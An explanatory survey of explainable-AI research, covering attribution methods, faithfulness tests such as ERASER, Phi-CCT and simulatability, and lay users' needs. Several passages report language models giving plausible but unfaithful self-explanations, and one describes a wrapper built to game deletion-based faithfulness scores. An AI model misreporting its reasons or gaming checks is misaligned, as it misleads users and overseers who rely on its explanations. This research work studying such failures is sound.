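# Turning interpretability explanations built for researchers into explanations for end users

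## What explanations do researchers use, and why are they hard for users?

Explainable AI is research that tries to show people why a computer model produced a particular output. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI programs called expert systems followed rules that people had written, and they could print those rules on request. *Explainable AI*, a set of lecture slides by Stumpf, reproduces a session in which a doctor types "why?" and Mycin, a medical program, prints the facts it has already established about the patient. Modern models have no such rules to print. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from those numbers.

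Researchers have built many interpretability tools, mostly for people like themselves. An end user (or lay user) is a person without machine learning training who uses a model or is affected by its output.

One small example will serve throughout. A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a text as positive or negative. Given the film review "The plot is dull but the ending is wonderful", the classifier returns "positive", with a probability of 0.80. Why positive, when half the review is a complaint? (The probabilities in this example are made up for illustration. The methods are real.)

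### Four kinds of explanation

An attribution score is a number stating how much one part of the input influenced the output. The simplest way to get one is to delete a word, run the classifier again and record the change:

score of a word = probability with the full review − probability without that word

Suppose the classifier behaves like this:

| Version of the review | Probability of "positive" |
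|---|---|
| Full review | 0.80 |
| Without "wonderful" | 0.10 |
| Without "dull" | 0.95 |
| Without either word | 0.50 |

Deletion gives "wonderful" a score of +0.70 and "dull" a score of −0.15. SHAP, one of the most widely used tools, instead builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. The words are the players, and each word's score is its average contribution over all the orders in which the words could be added to the review. If the other seven words stay in place, there are only two orders to average. When "dull" is added before "wonderful", it moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.10, a change of −0.40. When it is added afterwards, it moves the probability from 0.95 to 0.80, a change of −0.15. The average is −0.275. The same calculation gives "wonderful" +0.575, and the two scores add up to 0.30, the difference between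 the full review and the review without either word. With all nine words as players, there are 512 versions of the review to run, and each additional word doubles that number, so in practice the software approximates the scores.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes two other common families of explanation. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input and uses that model's weights as scores. Gradient-based methods calculate how fast the output would change if the numbers representing each word changed very slightly.

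For the same classifier and the same review, one method gives "dull" a score of −0.15 and another gives it −0.275. Both scores are correct because the methods measure different things, but a lay reader has to know what each method measures before either score is informative.

A highlight explanation drops the numbers and marks the most influential words, here probably "wonderful". It is much easier to read but loses information, such as whether a marked word pushed towards "positive" or against it. A single marked word cannot show that "but" contrasts two halves of a sentence, so Sun also studies highlights that mark pairs of words or phrases. In the film review, a phrase pair might link "the plot is dull" to "the ending is wonderful".

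A free-text explanation is written in ordinary sentences, such as "The reviewer finds the plot dull, but the praise for the ending outweighs this." Some systems predict first and explain afterwards, some write the explanation first and derive the answer from it, and some learn to do both together. A language model's explanation of its own answer is called a self-explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example similar to the film review, about a product that is "expensive but of high quality and very useful". The model can write out its reasoning step by step, name the words that mattered, or offer a counterfactual, which is an edited version of the review that would have changed the prediction. These explanations read naturally, but a language model that writes "the important word was *wonderful*" has not checked this by deleting the word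 and measuring the effect.

The remaining kind of explanation comes from inside the model. As a language model processes a text, it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word at each layer of calculation. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for sentiment in these lists. One of their methods takes the average activations at positive adjectives and subtracts the average at negative ones:

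sentiment direction = mean(positive activations) − mean(negative activations)

Measuring each word's activations along this direction gives a score that should be negative at "dull" and positive at "wonderful". Five ways of finding the direction gave similar results. Removing the direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on a standard set of film reviews by 76%, and nearly half of that loss came from removing it at commas alone. The models had been collecting the sentiment of a clause and storing it at neutral places such as punctuation and names.

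This discovery is valuable to a researcher, but knowing that the decisive evidence was on a comma doesn't help a filmgoer. Reading a model's sentiment off one direction is also a simplification, though a useful one. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on positive and negative versions of the same events, written in different tones and for different audiences. They found a shared sentiment direction in all three models, but it accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared difference between a positive text and its negative counterpart. Part of the rest varied with tone and audience.

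Interpretability software is built for specialists. According to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts two techniques (logit lens and activation patching) for a wider public, no earlier tool let non-experts apply them directly to the models that researchers study. A review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), describes interpretability as a diagnostic tool that helps researchers with safety problems, and calls for using it for human-centred purposes as well.

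### Faithfulness, plausibility and utility

Researchers judge these explanations by three standards, and mixing them up has caused much confusion. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. Utility is how much an explanation helps a person do a task, such as spotting a wrong answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for strictly separating faithfulness from plausibility.

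A second classifier might also label the film review positive, but for a bad reason: in its training data, reviews that mentioned an ending happened to be favourable. It would give the same label to a review that called the ending terrible. The earlier explanation, that the praise outweighs the complaint, would sound plausible here but would misdescribe how the classifier reached its label. Highlighting the word "ending" would be faithful, but most readers would think the tool was broken. A developer would find the same highlight useful because it exposes the fault. How useful an explanation is depends on who is reading it and what they are trying to do.

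An explanation can also be faithful and plausible but useless. If the original classifier depends on "wonderful", highlighting that word is correct and sensible, but a person who has just read a nine-word review has already noticed it.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. It might highlight "plot" and "ending" in the film review if the model labelled it correctly, but a comma and a full stop in a review with the wrong label. Users would soon learn to accept the answers with highlighted words, and they would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Better decisions in a user study are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

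People also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if people already knew how the model reached its answer, they would not need the explanation. This applies to experts as well as lay users, though experts can at least run tests. In the worst case Jacovi and Goldberg describe, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful reason for it. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

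Agarwal and colleagues think that language models have made the problem worse. Training on human text and human feedback makes the models good at producing reasons that people find convincing, but it doesn't guarantee that those reasons are the real ones. In one case they cite, a model had to say whether a sentence about a footballer taking a throw-in was plausible. When the experimenters swapped the order of the two options, the model changed its answer, and it justified both answers fluently.

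### Finding faults and contesting decisions

Developers mostly want explanations to find faults. The classic demonstration, which Stumpf reproduces from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, uses a deliberately bad image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 participants, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw any explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This is a strong result for a small study, but it is evidence about people who are close to being developers. The participants were graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course, because the task required some familiarity with misleading correlations.

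A developer can look at hundreds of predictions and retrain the model, while an end user typically has one output and must decide whether to accept or contest it. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a firm whose explanations of loan decisions would read something like "55% of the decision was decided by your age". An analyst can use this to check whether the model behaves as expected, but the applicant can't tell from it whether the decision was wrong, and can't change their age. A counterfactual such as "with an income $5,000 higher, you would have got the loan" gives the applicant something to act on or dispute. The organisations in the study considered counterfactuals easy for end users to understand, but had difficulty generating realistic ones.

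Studies of readers' reactions also suggest that researchers' explanations are hard for users. Participants in *Trust in Transparency* (2025) wanted explanations of their own case, and one asked what the confidence level "actually" meant. Another preferred to talk to someone at the bank. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data protection law requires of explanations, even the experts found SHAP plots confusing. One conceded that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". That may be true, since a list of factors at least shows customers what to ask about, but it is a low standard for an explanation.

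### Who gets the explanations?

The best-known evidence on this comes from the same deployment study, which Bhatt and colleagues presented at a conference in January 2020. They interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that explanations mostly went to machine learning engineers, who used them to debug models. Of the eight deployed uses they described in detail, five were for engineers, and the other three were for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. One of the eight involved a sentiment classifier for online posts, much like the running example. To see how easily the model would break, engineers ranked the words in a post by influence and changed the top ones until the label flipped, without involving the people who wrote the posts.

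Few explanations reached end users, partly for technical reasons. Some took too long to calculate, and others risked leaking private data. An insurer that wanted to show drivers the most similar past customers found that its method kept returning outliers. Explanations also exposed spurious correlations in the models, which are useful for engineers to see but awkward to show customers. Many organisations had also not decided what an explanation was for. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a follow-up workshop where 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers identified the same problems and asked for affected people to be involved in the design.

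Newer studies suggest that practitioners' and researchers' aims have changed more than their methods. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on explaining language software. Most gave justification as their motive, often to win users' trust, and fewer gave debugging. They still mainly used SHAP and LIME, and 11 of the 15 found their methods insufficient. In finance, according to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), one specialist had to build a "translation layer" by hand to turn the plots into categories that business colleagues recognised, and another used a language model to reword Shapley values, also for colleagues rather than customers. Developers often do poorly when they write for outsiders. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), most developers produced explanations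 that the intended nurses and patients would not be able to understand.

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 15 engineers and product staff at nine news organisations. None of the organisations reported explicitly using an explanation algorithm for its article recommendations. Three had internal dashboards for discussing the system with editors. Some interviewees doubted that readers wanted explanations, and one recalled a single enquiry, from a student, in the system's first year. Readers may not care why they see an article, but people have more reason to care why they were refused a loan, so these findings should not be generalised to every field.

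In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers and counted 128, or 0.7%, that tested explanations on people. This figure is probably too low because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", but not for the very common "user study". An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, put the share at one in five. Even by that count, most papers offer no evidence that anyone understood the explanation.

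The 2020 finding still seems to hold for attribution tools, though the evidence is a few small interview studies. The main change since then is that anyone can now ask a language model to explain its own answers. End users therefore get plenty of explanations, but these self-explanations have the weakest guarantee of faithfulness.

Turning a researcher's explanation into one that serves a user takes three stages. The first is to check whether a highlight or a sentence reflects what produced the model's output, and whether training can bring it closer. The second is to test whether this improves the model on new data, for example whether a classifier that relies on "wonderful" instead of "ending" does better on reviews unlike the ones it learned from. The third is to adapt the explanation for people without technical training, and to test whether they understand it and whether it helps them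 notice when "positive" is the wrong answer.

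## How is the faithfulness of an explanation tested?

Researchers test an explanation indirectly, by checking what it implies about other inputs, because there is no list of the model's real reasons to compare it with. A tester changes the input, runs the model again and compares the result with the expected one. For example, if the word "wonderful" made a classifier call a film review positive, deleting it should change the classifier's output.

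### Deleting the highlighted words

Deletion tests are the usual choice for highlight explanations. DeYoung and colleagues defined the two standard scores in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label:

comprehensiveness = confidence with the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

sufficiency = confidence with the full text − confidence with only the highlighted words

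Confidence here means the probability that the model gives to the label it chose for the full text. Suppose a classifier reads "The plot is dull but the ending is wonderful" and returns "positive" with a confidence of 0.90, and the explanation highlights "wonderful". Without that word, the confidence drops to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. With only that word, the confidence is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both scores are good, though the name "sufficiency" is confusing because a *low* score means that the highlighted words are sufficient. Some later papers reverse the sign, so it helps to check the formula before comparing scores.

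Highlighting the entire review would give a sufficiency of 0 and explain nothing, so testers have to control how many words are highlighted. *ERASER* either highlights as many words as people marked on average in that dataset, or averages the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. It also gives scores for randomly chosen words for comparison. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that these were the best possible measures, and critics soon found a serious problem.

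"The plot is dull but the ending is" is out-of-distribution data for a classifier that learned from complete reviews, meaning that it differs in kind from the training examples. When the confidence drops to 0.35, the cause could be the missing evidence or the broken sentence. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, credit the most concrete version of this objection to Hooker and colleagues, but don't accept it as it stands. They reply that there is no ambiguity for one particular trained model, because the tester removed the word and the confidence fell. Another model, trained on broken sentences, might have reacted differently.

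But they think a modified objection succeeds. A model is not trained on broken sentences, so its output on them depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers used to start training. In their example, a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and the tester replaces each word with a "mask" marker that never appeared in the training data. Every score then depends on how the model reacts to that marker. The explanation therefore partly reflects chance, though people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

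Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how to inflate scores on deletion tests. They trained a detector to tell ordinary film reviews from the fragments that deletion tests produce, and added it to an existing classifier. Ordinary reviews still went to the classifier, so its predictions and highlights for them stayed the same. When the detector recognised a review with its highlighted words removed, the system set the confidence in the original label to zero, which maximised the drop in confidence that the test measures.

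| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness | Comprehensiveness with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |

Random highlights with the wrapper scored far better than LIME without it. A developer is unlikely to cheat this crudely, but training a model to raise its comprehensiveness score could unintentionally teach it a similar trick.

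One solution is to train the model on incomplete inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example with most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing words. The comprehensiveness of the best highlights that a random search could find also fell by as much as 24 points out of 100, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the original scores. The solution is convincing for anyone training a new model, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

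Other replies involve a second model. Hooker and colleagues remove the top-ranked parts of each input from the training and test data, retrain the model, and measure how much accuracy falls. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. They also criticise EVAL-X, a separate evaluator trained on text with random gaps, which is meant to catch highlights that merely encode the answer. A system could highlight a full stop whenever it predicts "positive" and a comma whenever it predicts "negative", much like a hypothetical system described by Jacovi and Goldberg. Simple codes of this kind got optimal scores from EVAL-X.

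Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and fill the gap with fluent text, such as "The plot is dull but the ending is predictable". *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that an instruction-following Gemma model often treated texts as out-of-distribution when words were erased or masked, but not when a language model had replaced them. Hase and colleagues, however, found that when they averaged a classifier's predictions over generated replacements, it often lost over ten points more accuracy than with the best masking methods. The two findings may be compatible, since a fluent replacement can look normal and still change what the review means. The drop in confidence then depends on the substitute, so "predictable" and "terrible" would give different scores for the same highlight.

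### Sanity checks on attribution scores

A cruder test is whether an explanation depends on the model at all. Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), replaced a trained model's learned numbers with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compared the explanations before and after. (A saliency map marks the influential parts of an image, as a highlight does for text.) If a tool still highlights "wonderful" after the sentiment classifier is scrambled, it may be good at finding emotional words, but it is not explaining the classifier. Their other check compares explanations of a model trained on the real labels with explanations of one trained on shuffled labels. According to a technical review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), these checks showed that two popular image methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM,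 do not depend on the model's learned numbers or its training data.

Later work makes that verdict less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on images built so that one known object determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) pointed out that the original tests ignored whether a score was positive or negative, which could have skewed the results for methods where the sign matters. A failed check is therefore a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that the method ignores the model. Passing is also only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because the explanation can depend on the model's parameters and still be wrong about them.

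### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

Free-text explanations need another approach, because they often contain words that are not in the input. The explanation "The praise for the ending outweighs the complaint" contains neither "wonderful" nor "dull", so there is no obvious word to delete. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova et al., 2023) describes a test that inserts a new word into the input and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the inserted word. For example, a language model might switch from "positive" to "negative" when the film review is changed to "the ending is *supposedly* wonderful". If its explanation mentions only the dull plot, it omits the word that changed the answer.

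In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) asked the language model Qwen2.5-72B whether a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building implied that the man was outdoors. The model answered with 99.8% confidence that the description left the question open. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it answered with 93.8% confidence that he was outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implied being outdoors, and it did not mention "greyish". A reader would find this explanation sensible and could discover the omission only by comparing the two answers.

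The original test looks only at insertions that change the answer and counts how often the explanation mentions them. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input as its "explanation". The remedy is to count harmless insertions too, since a faithful explanation should usually leave those out. Imagine 100 insertions with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation does not mention it | Total |
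|---|---|---|---|
| Influential (the answer changed) | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Harmless (the answer stayed the same) | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Siegel and colleagues call their score Phi-CCT, short for phi-correlational counterfactual test. It is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no facts, namely whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. To calculate it, multiply the two cells where influence and mention agree, subtract the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

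Phi-CCT = (20 × 60 − 10 × 10) / √(30 × 70 × 30 × 70) = 1,100 / 2,100 ≈ 0.52

A score of 1 would mean that the explanations mentioned all the influential words and none of the harmless ones. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that a model scores zero if it always mentions the inserted word or never mentions it. By these standards 0.52 is high, since the two models they tested, each with about eight billion parameters, scored near zero before being trained on a reward derived from this score.

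Phi-CCT has its own weakness, which is that the score falls when few insertions change the model's answer. Most random insertions don't, and on one dataset only 1.4% of them changed Qwen's. If the explanations mentioned influential and harmless words at the same rates as in the table, but only one insertion in a hundred were influential, the score would drop from 0.52 to about 0.15, although the explanations would be no less informative. Wordy explanations also tend to score lower, because they are more likely to mention some of the many harmless words. Siegel and colleagues found that the same model appeared more faithful when they asked it to be concise.

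Their alternative, F-AUROC, avoids the problem. They ask for explanations of several lengths and record what share of the influential words and what share of the harmless words each length mentions. The score summarises how well the model separates influential words from harmless ones, from 0.5 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The explanations in the table would score 0.76, however rare the influential insertions were.

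Across 75 models from 13 families, the larger and more accurate ones were more faithful on every version of the test. This is encouraging, but the questions were everyday ones, where the real reason for a correct answer is usually also an acceptable one. Siegel and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to cases where the real reason would look bad. The tests are also narrow. The inserted words were all adjectives and adverbs, and the software only checked whether the explanation contained the word or a close variant. An explanation that briefly mentioned "greyish" would have passed, even if it didn't indicate that the word had decided the answer. Omitting an influential word is therefore good evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but mentioning it is much weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful.

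### Predicting what the model will do next

An explanation that captures how a model decides should help someone predict its other decisions, a property researchers call simulatability. Suppose an observer knows that a classifier labeled the film review positive and must guess how it will label "The plot is dull but the ending is terrible". The explanation "the praise for the ending outweighs the complaint" suggests that the label will change to negative. That prediction is probably right if the classifier relies on "wonderful", but wrong if it is the faulty classifier that treats any mention of an ending as positive. In the second case, the observer's mistake shows that the explanation was plausible but unfaithful.

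Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a score called normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30 ≈ 0.33, so the explanations removed a third of the errors. A gain of 0 means they made no difference, and a negative gain means they made the observer less accurate. Dividing by the original error rate makes the gain fairer to models that are already easy to predict, because explanations have fewer errors to remove.

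In the experiment, 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families answered yes-or-no questions and explained their answers. The questions came from seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. A typical question described a patient and asked whether the patient had heart disease. For most of the datasets, the experimenters paired each case with a real second case that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Using real cases avoids the odd sentences that come from inserting random words. There were 7,000 such pairs. Five language models, four of which were also among the 18, acted as observers. They saw the first question and answer, and predicted the answer to the second question with and without the explanation.

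Explanations helped for all 18 models, with average gains between 11.0 and 36.5%. A selection of the results:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
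| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The gains behind these averages varied widely by subject. The gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where some models had negative gains. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%. In a smaller test with questions about social stereotypes, two models had gains of 9.4% and 2.9%.

Between 5 and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not actively intervening. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the stated principle cannot have been the whole reason. The 5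 to 15% may include cases that were simply hard to predict, because the definition doesn't require that the observers would have been right without the explanation.

The study found little sign that the models concealed their use of sensitive information in the income task. Changes to a person's race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more likely. Changes to education and occupation did, which suggests that the models had trouble describing how they weighed the most relevant facts. Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. An observer who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for its explanations.

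Any sensible explanation might help observers, whoever wrote it, and the observers' behaviour gives some support for this. Without an explanation, they too often expected the answer to the second question to differ, wrongly predicting a change in 17 to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same. With an explanation, this fell to between 12 and 20%. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations worked better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

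Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide, and the consistency of the result supports this. But explanations from an outsider who saw only the question and the answer provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Self-explanations therefore seem to help prediction mostly through good general reasoning about the case, and only a little through self-knowledge.

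Among the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for the user, which averaged 135 words, helped more than the reasoning the models had produced before answering, which averaged 722. Explanations of answers that a model called high-confidence also helped more than explanations of low-confidence answers, even though the stated confidence did not predict whether the answer was correct.

However, the observers were language models, not people. The stronger observers predicted better than the weaker ones with and without explanations, but gained only about 5 percentage points from them, while the weaker ones gained 11 or 12. The experiment does not show how much a patient or a loan applicant would gain, or whether people can detect a misleading explanation when they see only one case.

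### Do the tests agree?

Tests of faithfulness often disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third score called infidelity can disagree about which of two explanations is better. In the film review example, highlighting "wonderful" gave a comprehensiveness of 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.05. Suppose a rival explanation highlights "but" as well, and the classifier's confidence is 0.20 without the two words and 0.75 with only those two words. The rival then has a comprehensiveness of 0.70, which is better, and a sufficiency of 0.15, which is worse. Both calculations are correct, but comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses without the highlighted words, while sufficiency measures how much it loses when it has only those words.

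Infidelity measures how poorly attribution scores predict the effect of altering the input. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that actually happens, so lower is better. Which explanation does better can depend on the changes the tester chooses. For the first version of the classifier, single-word deletion gave "dull" a score of −0.15, while the Shapley calculation gave it −0.275. If the tester deletes only one word at a time, the deletion scores predict every change exactly and have an infidelity of 0, while the Shapley scores have an infidelity of about 0.016. If the tester also deletes both words together and counts the three deletions equally, the infidelity is 0.021 for the deletion scores and 0.010 for the Shapley scores. The deletion scores do worse here because they predict a drop of 0.55 for the pair, when the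 real drop is 0.30.

The choice of test also affects whether larger models appear to explain themselves more faithfully. Siegel and colleagues found that they do. Mayne and colleagues found the same trend among the Qwen 3 models and to some extent the Gemma 3 models, but no clear trend among the commercial ones. They cite two other studies that used still other tests, of which one found mixed results and the other a negative trend.

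*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FaithMATE, the most systematic comparison of faithfulness tests for language models that reason before they answer. It covers six tests of reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Most of them check whether the answer depends on the trace, not whether a later explanation describes the decision correctly.

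| Test | What the tester does | Result expected from a faithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | Cuts the trace short | The model becomes less sure of its answer |
| Adding Mistake | Inserts an error and lets the model continue | The model becomes less sure of its answer |
| Filler Token | Replaces the trace with meaningless symbols | The model becomes less sure of its answer |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first part and lets the model continue | The answer stays the same |
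| CC-SHAP | Compares the input words that influenced the trace with those that influenced the answer | The same words influenced both |
| Unlearning | Removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model itself | The answer changes |

Earlier comparisons had applied several tests to the same traces and found that the verdicts differed. FaithMATE instead checks whether training a model to score better on one test also raises its scores on the others, as it should if they all measure the same thing. The experimenters sampled several traces for each question, scored them with one test, and trained the model towards the best-scoring ones. They used three open models with four to eight billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on logic.

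Among the first four tests in the table, training on one raised the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. If the tests had nothing in common and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, about 36 would have risen, so the connection is fairly weak. Training on the Adding Mistake test lowered the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. A plausible reason is that most of the tests reward a model for reacting to changes in its reasoning, while Paraphrasing rewards it for ignoring a change that leaves the meaning intact. A model that has learned to react to every change will therefore do badly on Paraphrasing.

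The unlearning test was more closely connected to the others. Training on it improved scores on the other tests in 24 of 30 cases for science and 23 of 25 for logic, and training on one of the first four tests improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Sun and colleagues recommend unlearning as the more reliable target. But the gains were small, and much of the improvement on the first four tests came from traces that fitted their answers better, for example by no longer giving reasons against the option the model then chose. This makes the traces more coherent, but not necessarily more faithful. Sun and colleagues do not claim that any of the six tests is valid. Because there is no known set of true reasons to compare against, even perfect agreement between the tests would show only that they measured the same thing, which might not be faithfulness.

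The FaithMATE study is also a chapter of Sun's doctoral thesis, in which Sun argues that no single measure is enough for every task. Two other chapters apply this view to highlights. One presents a framework for evaluating several kinds of highlight explanation by several properties instead of by a single score. The other covers highlights meant to show which parts of a supplied text a language model used, for instance when answering a question from a document.

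When tests disagree, Shanklin and colleagues suggest choosing between them by asking what the explanation is for, and then justifying three decisions: which changes to the input to try, what counts as a good result, and how to combine the results. Their example is the notice an American lender must send when it refuses someone credit, which has to state the principal reasons. They examined a bank's proposed method, which selects a fixed number of reasons using a version of the Shapley calculation. The legal purpose of the notice justified some of the bank's choices but left others open. A lender could therefore follow a sensible procedure and still give an applicant different reasons from those that another equally defensible test would have supported.

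## How can highlighted-word explanations be made faithful?

If highlights do badly on these tests, a developer can improve the method that produces them or change the model so that the highlights describe it more accurately. Most research on this dates from 2020 to 2023 and used small text classifiers.

### Calculating highlights with a formula

An attribution algorithm is a fixed formula that turns a model's calculations into a score for each word. Examples include single-word deletion, the Shapley calculation, and integrated gradients, which moves in steps from a blank input to the real one and adds up the gradients along the way. A developer can apply such a formula to a trained classifier without affecting its accuracy, then highlight the words with the highest scores.

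However, a formula has no adjustable numbers, so training cannot improve it, and more exact scores take more computation. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off in *UNIREX* on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. The comprehensiveness of integrated gradients rose from 0.119 with 3 steps to 0.265 with 50 and 0.278 with 1,000, but 1,000 steps took over 200 times as long as 3.

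Training can still change the model that the formula describes. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, start from the observation that irrelevant words often get sizeable, erratic gradients. During training, their method ranks the words in each text by gradient and overwrites the lowest-ranked ones with more important words from earlier in the text. It then penalises the model if its prediction changes:

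loss = error on the label + λ × difference between the two predictions

A loss is a number that training minimizes, and λ sets how much the second part of the loss matters. The model gradually learns to ignore the low-ranked words. Training this way doubles the memory needed, and in one image experiment each pass through the data took 75 seconds instead of 24.

Chan and colleagues included saliency-guided training in their comparison. Averaged over five datasets, its sufficiency score was 0.180, compared with 0.298 for 3-step integrated gradients on an ordinary model (lower is better). Comprehensiveness was nearly the same, at 0.194 compared with 0.188. That fits the method, which trains the model to predict from the important words alone but never tests what happens without them.

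### Showing the classifier only the selected words

A select-then-predict pipeline uses one component to choose words and another to predict the label from those words alone. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, built a simple version called FRESH. They train an ordinary classifier on full texts, use any attribution method to pick the words most important to its predictions, and then train a new classifier on the selected words alone. If the selection from "The plot is dull but the ending is wonderful" is "wonderful", the new classifier cannot have used "dull". Jain and colleagues therefore call the highlight faithful by construction.

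Classifiers that read only the highlighted words are usually less accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, compared FRESH with similar classifiers that read the full text. FRESH's error rate was 90% higher on a sentiment dataset, 50% higher on news topics and 20% higher on long film reviews, but no higher on a reading comprehension dataset. In the tests by Chan and colleagues, accuracy fell from 93.8 to 78.8% on SST and from 63.6 to 24.8%, not far above guessing, on a set of commonsense questions. However, *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) reports that FRESH scored 97.1 on Yelp reviews with one attribution method, against 96.9 for a classifier that read the full text.

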